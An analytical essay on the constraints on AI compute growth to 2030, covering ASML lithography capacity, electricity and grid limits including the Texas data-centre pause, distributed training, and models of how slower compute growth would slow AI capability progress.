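A lithography machine prints a pattern by shining light onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The pattern comes from a mask, which works like a stencil. Further steps add or remove material where the light fell, and the process repeats for the next layer. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers. The 20 with the finest details need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and older machines that use longer wavelengths print the rest.

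The machine makes this light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin. The first pulses flatten each droplet, and a stronger one heats it until it gives off EUV light. Glass lenses would absorb that light, so curved mirrors with many extremely thin coatings direct it to the mask and then to the wafer. The machine scans an area of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, moving the mask and the wafer in opposite directions with accelerations of about nine times gravity. Successive layers must line up to within about 3 nanometres.

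ASML assembles each machine over several months, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and reassembles it there. Jacobs's *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* (2026) notes that a single missing part can hold up assembly. ASML also has trouble finding enough skilled workers in the Netherlands. NOS's *ASML verwacht nog altijd omzetverdubbeling, ondanks vertraging herstel* put the time from order to delivery at 12 to 18 months in 2024.

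Price does little to limit demand for ASML's lithography machines. Patel estimates it takes about 3.5 of them, costing $1.2 billion, to supply chips for one gigawatt of data centres a year. Those data centres cost about $50 billion, so ASML could double its price and hardly change the cost of AI. It has begun to charge more, but that doesn't give it the trained technicians and finished mirrors it needs to build more machines.

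In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would add 30% to its capacity of about 65 standard EUV machines for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. By October, its managers were saying that planned output for both years would fall short of demand and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

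Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML is considering perhaps a dozen machines beyond the 110 for 2028. The first part of its new site in Eindhoven will not open until 2029. Patel partly blamed Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, for the slow expansion, but ASML's chief executive said in October that neither Zeiss nor the other suppliers were the limit.

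Plans this far ahead often go wrong. According to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*, ASML planned in November 2022 to be able to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It shipped 44 in 2025. Weak orders probably explain much of the gap, since the chip market recovered more slowly than the industry had hoped. This shows why ASML and its suppliers hesitate to build for demand that customers forecast but have not paid for.

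### How much compute the machines allow

Dylan Patel estimated how many AI chips the world could make in 2030 from the supply of these machines. His firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on chip supply to AI companies, chipmakers and hedge funds, so it benefits when clients worry about shortages. But he gave enough numbers for others to check the result.

He starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips: about 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. The rest is arithmetic:

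- At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million. The others bring the total to about 2 million, or roughly five exposures for each of the other wafers.
- One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. That gives 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9, or about 590,000 exposures a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
- Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. With 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a rise to 100 a year by 2030, they would have about 700.
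- If all 700 served AI, they could supply 700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

Patel's estimate of current additions is 20 to 30 gigawatts a year, so 200 would be a large increase.

#### Testing the estimate

Some of the machines will still be needed to make chips for phones, PCs and other products. If those uses took half of the machines, the limit for AI would be 100 gigawatts. Patel mentions these other uses but doesn't estimate their share. Half is only a guess, and even that would be a big increase for AI from 2025, when it took an eighth of advanced processor wafers.

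ASML's newer plans raise the total slightly. Adding 65 machines, then 85, then 110 a year to the initial 275 gives about 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts. However, machines that arrive during 2030 can contribute little to that year's chips. The 645 machines in place by the end of 2029 would be enough for 184 gigawatts, so the delay roughly offsets the gain from the new plans.

The speed of the machines could matter more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260, both more than three times Patel's figure of 75. Rated speeds assume favourable conditions, but in a working factory some layers need a longer exposure and machines wait for other equipment. As a rough check, at 75 wafers an hour the 250 to 300 installed machines could make about 150 to 180 million exposures a year. The 3.5 million advanced processor wafers that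 Epoch AI counts for 2025 needed at most 70 million. Memory and development work used some of the remainder, but there is no sign in these figures that the existing machines average much more than 75 wafers an hour.

Newer machines should be faster, and ASML sells upgrades that speed up installed ones. If the average speed rose by half by 2030, the 755 machines could supply 324 gigawatts, or 162 gigawatts if half of them were used for AI.

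Chip and memory production would have to grow too. Two hundred gigawatts would need 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, over three times the 2025 output of all 3 to 5 nm wafers. It would also need 34 million memory wafers a year, or 2.8 million a month. Patel thinks the memory makers may reach a million a month. If each of the three did so, AI would use nearly all of their output. His 200 gigawatts is therefore best read as what the supply of lithography machines would allow if chipmakers built enough factories to use them.

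Gigawatts are also an awkward unit because computation per watt keeps changing. Patel notes that with better cooling, designers could run chips at two watts per square millimetre instead of one, but might gain only 20% in performance. The same wafers would then account for twice the gigawatts but only 1.2 times the computation. More efficient chips, by contrast, do more computation per gigawatt. At the long-run gain of 1.28-fold a year, computation per gigawatt would grow 2.7-fold over four years.

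Older factories could provide some extra supply. Chipmakers can produce 7 nm chips without EUV, and Patel thinks they might do so for AI if computing power became valuable enough. He doubts it would help much, because spreading a model across many weaker chips wastes time moving data between them. He cites Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which he says have about 20 times the throughput of the earlier Hopper chips on some models at a given response speed. But he also says the two use the same generation of manufacturing process, which suggests much of the gain came from design and networking. Some of those improvements could carry over to chips from older factories.

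#### The limit compared with current plans

Patel's 200 gigawatts is more than any single company plans to build. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of building a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. That would take about a quarter of Patel's total, or about half if phones and other products kept half of the machines. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029, and Patel assumes that Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these come to 256 gigawatts a year, more than the machines would allow at Patel's speeds. But these are ambitions, and nobody has placed orders on that scale.

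A comparison with the present trend is more useful. Suppose that AI chips with a total power of 25 gigawatts enter service in 2026, and that sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If computation per watt improves 1.28-fold a year, the power of new chips has to grow 1.95-fold. The table sets this against ASML's October plans, with Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt and all machines delivered by the end of each year:

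| Year | Gigawatts needed for 2.5-fold growth | Possible if AI gets all machines | Possible if AI gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 49 | 121 | 61 |
| 2028 | 95 | 153 | 76 |
| 2029 | 186 | 184 | 92 |
| 2030 | 364 | 216 | 108 |

The supply of lithography machines falls short in 2028 if AI gets half of them and in 2029 if it gets all of them, which matches Patel's view of when they become the main limit. The 2028 shortfall would come a year later if the machines were 50% faster by then, or if chips' work per watt grew 1.5 times each year, because AI would then need only 69 gigawatts in 2028.

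From about 2028 or 2029, lithography sets a limit on compute that is below the present trend but keeps rising. ASML's plans would increase the number of machines by about 17% in 2030. Multiplying this by the 1.28-fold gain per watt gives growth of about 1.5-fold a year in sales of computing power, even if AI's share of the machines stayed the same and none became faster.

Money might run short at about the same time. At $50 billion a gigawatt, even the 108 gigawatts that half of the machines could make possible in 2030 would cost $5.4 trillion, about 5% of world output.

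The limit could also rise. In March, Patel thought even very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. By October, ASML was planning about 110 for 2028. Orders for 2029 and 2030 would give its suppliers a reason to expand again, but most of the extra machines would arrive too late to make many chips before 2030.

### A sudden loss of supply

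All of these estimates assume that factories keep running, and most of the important factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced processor wafers and does essentially all of the CoWoS packaging, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. New investment is going to the same countries, which accounted for 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 13% for the United States.

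Patel thinks that if a war or blockade shut down Taiwan's factories, Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, instead of the hundreds he expects by 2030. Existing chips would still work. If AI companies had 100 gigawatts running at the time, the new supply would add 10% to 20% in the first year, though some of it would have to replace chips that failed.

China has already been through a smaller shock of this kind. It was a major buyer of HBM in 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December alone. American export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market to HBM exports.

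A shock like the loss of Taiwan could cause a capability plateau, but a forecast has to estimate that risk separately from the slowdown in the table. Lithography supply tightens gradually, and analysts can see this coming in ASML's order book. The chance of a war over Taiwan depends on governments, and trends in chip production are almost no help in predicting it.

Recovery would also depend mainly on building new factories. TSMC's engineers could take their knowledge to Arizona or elsewhere, but the factories would take two to three years to build and need hundreds of machines. ASML would have difficulty supplying the machines because they contain chips from Taiwan.

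## The limits in electricity, sites and construction time

Even with enough chips, developers need data centers to house them and electricity to run them. In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on large training runs. Developers have since found ways to generate their own power, and chips now look slightly more likely to be the first limit in the late 2020s. It is hardest to predict whether local people and their governments will allow construction.

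### From a training run to a power requirement

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The other equipment in the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and power conversion add another 10% to 30%, so each chip needs about 1,700 watts. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 therefore needed about 27 megawatts.

The same method works for a planned run. Take the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030, and suppose the run lasts 200 days:

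- 200 days is 17.3 million seconds, so the cluster has to do 1.2e22 useful operations a second.
- An H100 can do 2e15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers Meta used. At 40% utilisation it does 8e14, so the run needs 14.5 million H100s.
- At 1,700 watts each, they would draw 25 gigawatts.
- If chips in 2030 do four times as much work per watt, as Epoch AI projected, the run needs about 6 gigawatts.

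The same run would need 12 gigawatts if completed in 100 days, or 4 gigawatts if spread over 300 days.

These figures fall within the forecast in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the American electricity industry's research institute prepared with Epoch AI. It expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, up from about 0.1 in early 2025. The forecast rests on a simple relation:

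growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and duration 1.15-fold, the power required grows 2.6-fold a year. EPRI did not model whether suppliers could deliver that much power, and it thought the top of its range less likely.

Training for longer reduces the power a developer needs, but runs will soon reach a practical limit. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish with a better model. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer who wants compute to grow 4.2-fold a year has to increase power threefold a year rather than 2.1-fold, assuming efficiency still improves 1.4-fold a year.

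Under the assumptions used earlier for lithography, 2.5-fold growth in industry-wide sales of computing power would require about 49 gigawatts of new AI chips in 2027 and 95 in 2028. These figures include only the power the servers draw. Patel adds 20% to 30% for cooling and losses, and power companies also keep generators in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. Depending on the size of the reserve, 100 gigawatts of servers need roughly 125 to 165 gigawatts of generators.

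### Where the delays come from

A developer can often finish a data centre before the grid is ready to serve it. Satellite images and permits collected for Epoch AI's *AI data centers* show that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The grid's own equipment can take much longer, although these estimates by Epoch AI date from 2024 and waits may have changed:

| Item | Typical wait |
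|---|---|
| New long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |
| Connection of a new power station to the US grid | About 5 years |
| Large transformer, which changes the voltage | Up to 2 years |
| Construction of a gas or solar power station | Under 2 years |

The most efficient gas power stations use combined-cycle turbines, which recover energy from their own exhaust heat. Only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make these on a large scale. In Patel's interview, the host recalled an estimate from Patel's firm that the three could make 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. AI companies will get only part of that. The host also relayed Elon Musk's complaint that the wait for one type of turbine blade extends beyond 2030. Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

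Skilled labour is short too. About 5,000 people worked at the peak on a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe is building for OpenAI. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts would need about 420,000 workers. If each site takes two years, adding 100 gigawatts every year means having 200 gigawatts under construction at once, which could require close to 830,000 workers. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, though many of the workers building data centres would be in other trades. Patel calls labour a huge constraint but expects factories in Asia to assemble whole sections of data centres, with power, cooling and cables already connected, so that fewer people are needed on site.

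### The pause in Texas

Local consent for data centres can disappear quickly, as it did in Texas. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, cites a CNN estimate that a quarter of America's planned AI construction is in the state. In November 2025 the governor, Greg Abbott, was promoting Texas as the centre of AI development. On 3 August 2026 he ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited the projects.

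Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, also postponed a study of how much power it could give the first group of applicants. The order has large exemptions. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that it does not cover projects that supply their own power or projects outside ERCOT's territory.

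In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). This change did not cover grid connections, which Abbott had tied to the audit. On 3 December KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95% of the projects had answered and that ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December. The state's utility regulator was to discuss the results a week later.

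The pause may continue after the audit ends. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. An environmental policy expert quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) says extending the pause is largely within the governor's power. Ending the industry's tax breaks would require approval from the Republican-controlled state senate.

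If Texas added no data centre capacity for a year and nobody sent the chips elsewhere, growth in new computing power would fall from 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold that year. This estimate relies on Patel's figure that more than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, which makes a quarter of American construction about 18% of the world's. The real effect should be smaller, because developers can generate their own power or move, and work continues at sites that already have connections. A halt across several large states would have a larger effect, and is now conceivable. New York began a year-long halt in July, IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports, and a Gallup poll in May found seven in ten Americans opposed to data centres in their own communities.

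### Why connection queues exaggerate demand

The 1,800 projects in ERCOT's queue have requested 474 gigawatts. The highest demand the Texas grid had ever met was 91 gigawatts, on 22 July, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). Data centres account for about 90% of the requested power, or 427 gigawatts. At Patel's figure of $50 billion a gigawatt, building all of these data centres would cost $21 trillion, around a fifth of the world's yearly output. The chair of the state's utility regulator has said much of this demand will never materialise.

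Britain's grid connection queue grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, and data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the increase. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by a brokerage's technology chief, explains why developers request more than they will use. Places are scarce and anyone who waits may lose access, so developers have reason to apply early and in several locations, even without a customer or financing. Ofgem, the British regulator, has proposed requiring them to pay commitment fees and prove progress. A 2025 Texas law requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within the state, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and show that they control a site.

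A long grid-connection queue is poor evidence of future supply or demand. It can still delay real projects, since the grid operator has to separate them from speculative ones. Completed buildings are a much better measure. Oracle said in September that six of the eight buildings in Abilene had been delivered, which Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts.

### Whether on-site generation can keep up

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power would be the first limit reached, based on the cautious assumption that American data centres would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, about 15% a year. Epoch AI recognised that AI companies might pay for new power stations, but doubted whether transmission lines, transformers and permits would arrive in time.

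Patel argues that developers can avoid most of those delays by generating power on site. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment. Besides the large turbines, they sell adapted aircraft engines, ship engines, piston engines like those in lorries, and fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Developers can also combine solar panels with batteries. Patel expects each type to supply tens of gigawatts by 2030, and about half of new data centre capacity to have its own power by then.

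This equipment costs up to $3,500 a kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant, but the difference is small relative to the cost of the chips it powers. At 1.7 kilowatts per H100, the extra $2,000 a kilowatt comes to $3,400 a chip, or about 8 cents an hour over five years. Fuel and financing would add to that, but Patel's estimate that doubling the price of power adds about 10 cents an hour is plausible. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run and rents for $2 or more, so few developers would leave one idle to avoid the extra cost of power.

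The quantity of power needed is a bigger concern than its cost. If AI gets half of the world's lithography machines, chipmakers could supply about 325 gigawatts of new AI chips from 2027 to 2030. Those chips would need at least 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, not counting reserves. Patel's "hundreds of gigawatts" of equipment orders might cover this, but some orders can be double-counted, as in grid queues. Deposits make the orders more credible but don't guarantee delivery. The United States added only about 25 gigawatts of gas power a year from 2000 to 2010, and new plants also need pipelines.

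Patel's other source of power is the existing grid. Utilities build enough capacity to meet demand on the hottest days, so some of it sits idle for most of the year. He estimates that batteries and rarely used backup plants could cover those peaks and free 20% of the American grid, or about 200 gigawatts. That would be half of the 400 gigawatts, but it can be freed only once, and he admits the regulation would be difficult.

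Patel is probably right that chips will be the first limit. Engines and fuel cells come from more suppliers than advanced chips do, and a developer can accept an inefficient generator more easily than an outdated processor. But local opposition could block on-site gas plants, because they add noise and pollution to the complaints people already have about data centres. Delays at individual sites are already common, and Patel says that several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have brought capacity online late.

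### Training one model at several sites

A developer who can't get 6 gigawatts at one site can split a training run among several sites. Each site processes a different part of a batch of training data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The sites then combine their results and update their copies of the model before starting the next batch. EPRI reports that Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area and has built linked clusters 25 to 80 kilometres apart.

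Training one model across several sites takes a great deal of network capacity. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis considers a model with 16 trillion adjustable numbers. At 8 bits each, an update is 128 terabits, and the sites have to send roughly twice that to combine their results. One large network switch, at 51 terabits a second, would take 5 seconds to carry it. A 300-day run would then have time for about 5 million updates, enough for only 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected many faster switches working together to provide links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second by 2030, which would allow 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Laying more fibre is routine and, though expensive, costs little compared with the chips.

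The distance between sites still leaves room for a much larger training run. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre linking sites across the United States. Each update needs two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds, so 300 days allow about 240 million updates. If each update processes 60 million tokens, the run could reach 6e31 FLOP, which is 300 times the compute of the run in the worked example.

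A delay also builds up inside each site. Data has to pass through the layers of a model in order, and then back again, before the next update can begin. For a run of fixed length, this sets a ceiling:

largest run = (length of run / shortest time per update) × FLOP per update

Developers can raise the last term by using larger batches, but beyond some size the extra data in each batch improves the model very little. Larger models also need more operations in sequence, which lengthens each update. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for this limit, 3e30 FLOP, is 15 times the 2e29 run, so at fourfold growth a year, training runs would reach it about two years after 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, efficiency falls before clusters reach the absolute limit, and going past that limit would require better connections between chips or a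 different training method.

Spreading a training run across several sites removes the need to find one enormous site. It doesn't reduce the total electricity or number of chips required. Developers still prefer large campuses where they can get them, because a single site is simpler to operate.

### Whether longer building times slow growth

Edelman and Ho argue in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that growth could slow even if nothing runs out. Investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold one, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. As the sums rise, each round takes longer:

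| Investment by one developer | What it waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Their best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the next tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would fall to 1.8-fold a year, and a second extra year would lower it to 1.6-fold. In their own projection, a cluster worth a trillion dollars arrives around 2035 instead of 2030.

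The argument depends on investors waiting for results. If they order the next data centre while the last is under construction, a longer lead time delays every project but needn't reduce the rate of growth. Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 suggest large companies are not waiting. OpenAI's spending has also accelerated since the article appeared, with spending in 2026 roughly three times that of 2025. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than the date Epoch AI now gives.

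The paper treats the size of the effect as uncertain. One passage puts the added delay at eight months per tenfold increase, but allows that it could be four. The paper also notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. So far the evidence is against a slowdown from lead times alone, but the argument could become stronger again if AI revenue disappointed, because investors would then have a reason to wait for results, and each round would take years.

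### Data centres in orbit

Musk wants to avoid the limits on power and building sites by putting AI chips on satellites, where sunlight provides almost free power and nobody needs a local building permit. Patel replies that energy accounts for only 10% to 15% of a cluster's cost, so free power saves little. He thinks the main difficulty is getting unreliable chips to work and dealing with their failures. On Earth, technicians have to reseat or return about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installation. Companies sending chips to orbit would have to test them on the ground, take the machines apart and launch them. If that took six months, it would use up a tenth of a chip's five-year working life.

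Networking is also harder in space. Large models run on many chips at once, and today's Starlink satellites exchange data at about 100 gigabits a second, less than a single AI chip needs in a large cluster. Cheaper launches and better laser links might eventually solve these problems. But orbital data centres would use chips from the same factories as those on the ground, so moving chips to space adds no computing power as long as chip supply is the limiting factor. Patel doesn't expect orbital data centres to make sense before 2030.

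## What slower growth in computing power would do to AI progress

Limits on chips, power and money will probably slow the growth of compute rather than stop it. Frontier developers' compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but that may fall to 2.5-fold a year and later perhaps to 1.5-fold.

How much AI progress would slow depends mainly on whether better methods also need growing compute. If they do, a fall in compute growth from fourfold to 1.5-fold could cut progress to less than a third of its present pace. If they don't, the same fall would leave progress at over 60% of its present pace.

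### Why progress might slow in proportion to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, it would double once a year instead of twice, and the horizon would also double half as often.

The argument has four steps:

1. The horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then
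   growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)
2. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute E. Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:
   yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ
   Here λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better.
3. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means
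   growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E
4. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then
   growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

In this model λ and β are constants, but γ could fall as models get larger. So far it seems to have stayed the same, because both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model can only happen if γ is constant. If γ remains constant, any cut in the growth rate of compute will cut the growth rate of the horizon by the same proportion.

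Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months, or three times a year, while compute doubles twice a year. Each doubling of compute then comes with 1.5 doublings of the horizon:

- If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles 1.32 times. The horizon doubles 1.98 times, or about every 6 months.
- If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, it doubles 0.58 times. The horizon doubles 0.88 times, or about every 14 months.

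A doubling every 14 months is 29% of the original pace, just above the 25% that would count as a capability plateau. Progress would plateau only if growth in compute stayed below about 1.4-fold a year.

The slowdown would also be gradual, because the installed stock of chips responds slowly to changes in sales. If sales growth suddenly dropped from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. For a developer with a constant share of that stock, the horizon would double about every 9 months in the first year and every 11 to 12 months in the third.

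### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models trained with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of log horizon against log training compute, and the lines for different model families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each comes in several sizes trained in much the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests. For Llama they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

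The researchers fitted a single slope to 30 data points spanning about a 10,000-fold range of compute. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 means every point lies exactly on a line of that slope. The horizons of the largest models levelled off somewhat, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the ratio of data to model size fell as the models got larger. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the amount that a model with well-balanced data and size would have needed to reach the same error, R² rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute lengthens the horizon roughly 2.8-fold.

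This is decent evidence that compute lengthens horizons at a steady rate, at least for older models. However, it covers only the effect of training compute on the horizon. The claim that progress slows in *proportion* to compute also depends on how experimental compute improves algorithms, and comparing models that share the same algorithms can't test that.

The levelling at the top may also be real. When the researchers allowed the line to curve, the fit improved again, to 0.972. With the curved line, slower growth in compute slowed progress more, because each further gain in the horizon needed more compute than the one before.

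### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues used the rule to estimate dates, based on OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute up to 2030. In that forecast, compute growth follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and that the amount of compute each dollar buys would increase as fast as it had since 2018.

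On this path, models reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% success on such tasks seven years later than the old trend implied. For one-week tasks at 50% success, the delay is only about two years, or seven years if the trend line curves.

Harder milestones are delayed more because every remaining doubling adds to the delay. If the doubling time rises from 4 months to 14, each one adds 10 months. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach a month. If the 80% horizon were a quarter as long, it would need two more doublings, adding another 20 months to the delay. Higher reliability matters because, as METR notes, some work is worth automating only when a model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

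The dates are already outdated because they start from the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every 7 months, and it has since grown faster. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A month of work (about 160 hours) is 3.7 doublings beyond that, which would take 15 months at the 4-month rate, 23 months at the 6-month rate and a little over four years at the 14-month rate.

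### Adding research staff

The basic model treats experimental compute as the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers by defining research effort as E^(1−a) × L^a, where E is experimental compute and L is the number of researchers. They use an estimate for OpenAI of a = 0.67, so 1% more researchers increases research effort by 0.67%, and 1% more compute increases it by 0.33%. If the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including researchers changes the result little because their number grows much more slowly than compute.

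The table extends this comparison. It starts from a horizon that doubles every 4 months while compute grows fourfold a year, and gives the doubling time in months if compute grows more slowly. The first row uses the 3.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms that the researchers infer from their data.

| What algorithmic progress depends on | Compute grows 2.5-fold | Compute grows 1.5-fold | Compute stops growing |
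|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor anything that slows with it | 4.9 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Compute and human researchers | 5.6 | 10 | 28 |
| Compute alone | 6.1 | 14 | Keeps lengthening |

A plateau here means a doubling time of 16 months or more, which is a quarter of the original pace or slower. None of the three assumptions produces a plateau while compute still grows 1.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, the assumptions in the second and third rows would produce one, but the assumption in the first row would not.

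Developers could soften a slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training, but they wouldn't gain much. Final training runs take about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. Raising that share to 40% would quadruple training compute and cut compute for experiments by a third. With λ/β at about 0.95, the researchers' figure for OpenAI, the horizon would be 1.6 times as long. At a 4-month doubling time, that is a one-time gain of less than three months of progress.

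### Whether automated researchers could replace compute

AI systems that do research could add far more labour than hiring can. In the equation that includes staff, if compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, labour would have to grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to compensate. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold, labour would have to grow 12-fold a year. But that equation assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute, and researchers disagree about whether it can.

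In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If developers respond to a 1% fall in its relative price by using over 1% more compute per researcher, the two are substitutes, and plentiful labour could replace compute. If they increase it by less than 1%, the two are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more compute.

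Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They first found that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, the companies used 2.58% more of it relative to labour, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then counted compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the best models. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the models keep growing. On this measure the response was −0.10%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A response of zero would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

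The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, lacking a better estimate, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. The result probably depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Researchers who can learn from a run a thousandth of the full size need much less compute, and if AI systems became better than people at such predictions, they would ease the shortage directly.

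#### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's contribution to its own development would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would accelerate even with no growth in compute or staff. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

gain in algorithms per unit of research effort × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic gain > 1

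They set the first at about 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in algorithms or compute adds 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition therefore holds if each extra point makes research at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% for each of the 16 points. The researchers think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to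 4% a point.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, its strength is about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5), so an initial improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. But the initial improvements have to come from growth in compute and staff. As long as the feedback's strength stays constant and below 1, halving that growth also halves the total, so AI assistance doesn't make progress any less dependent on compute.

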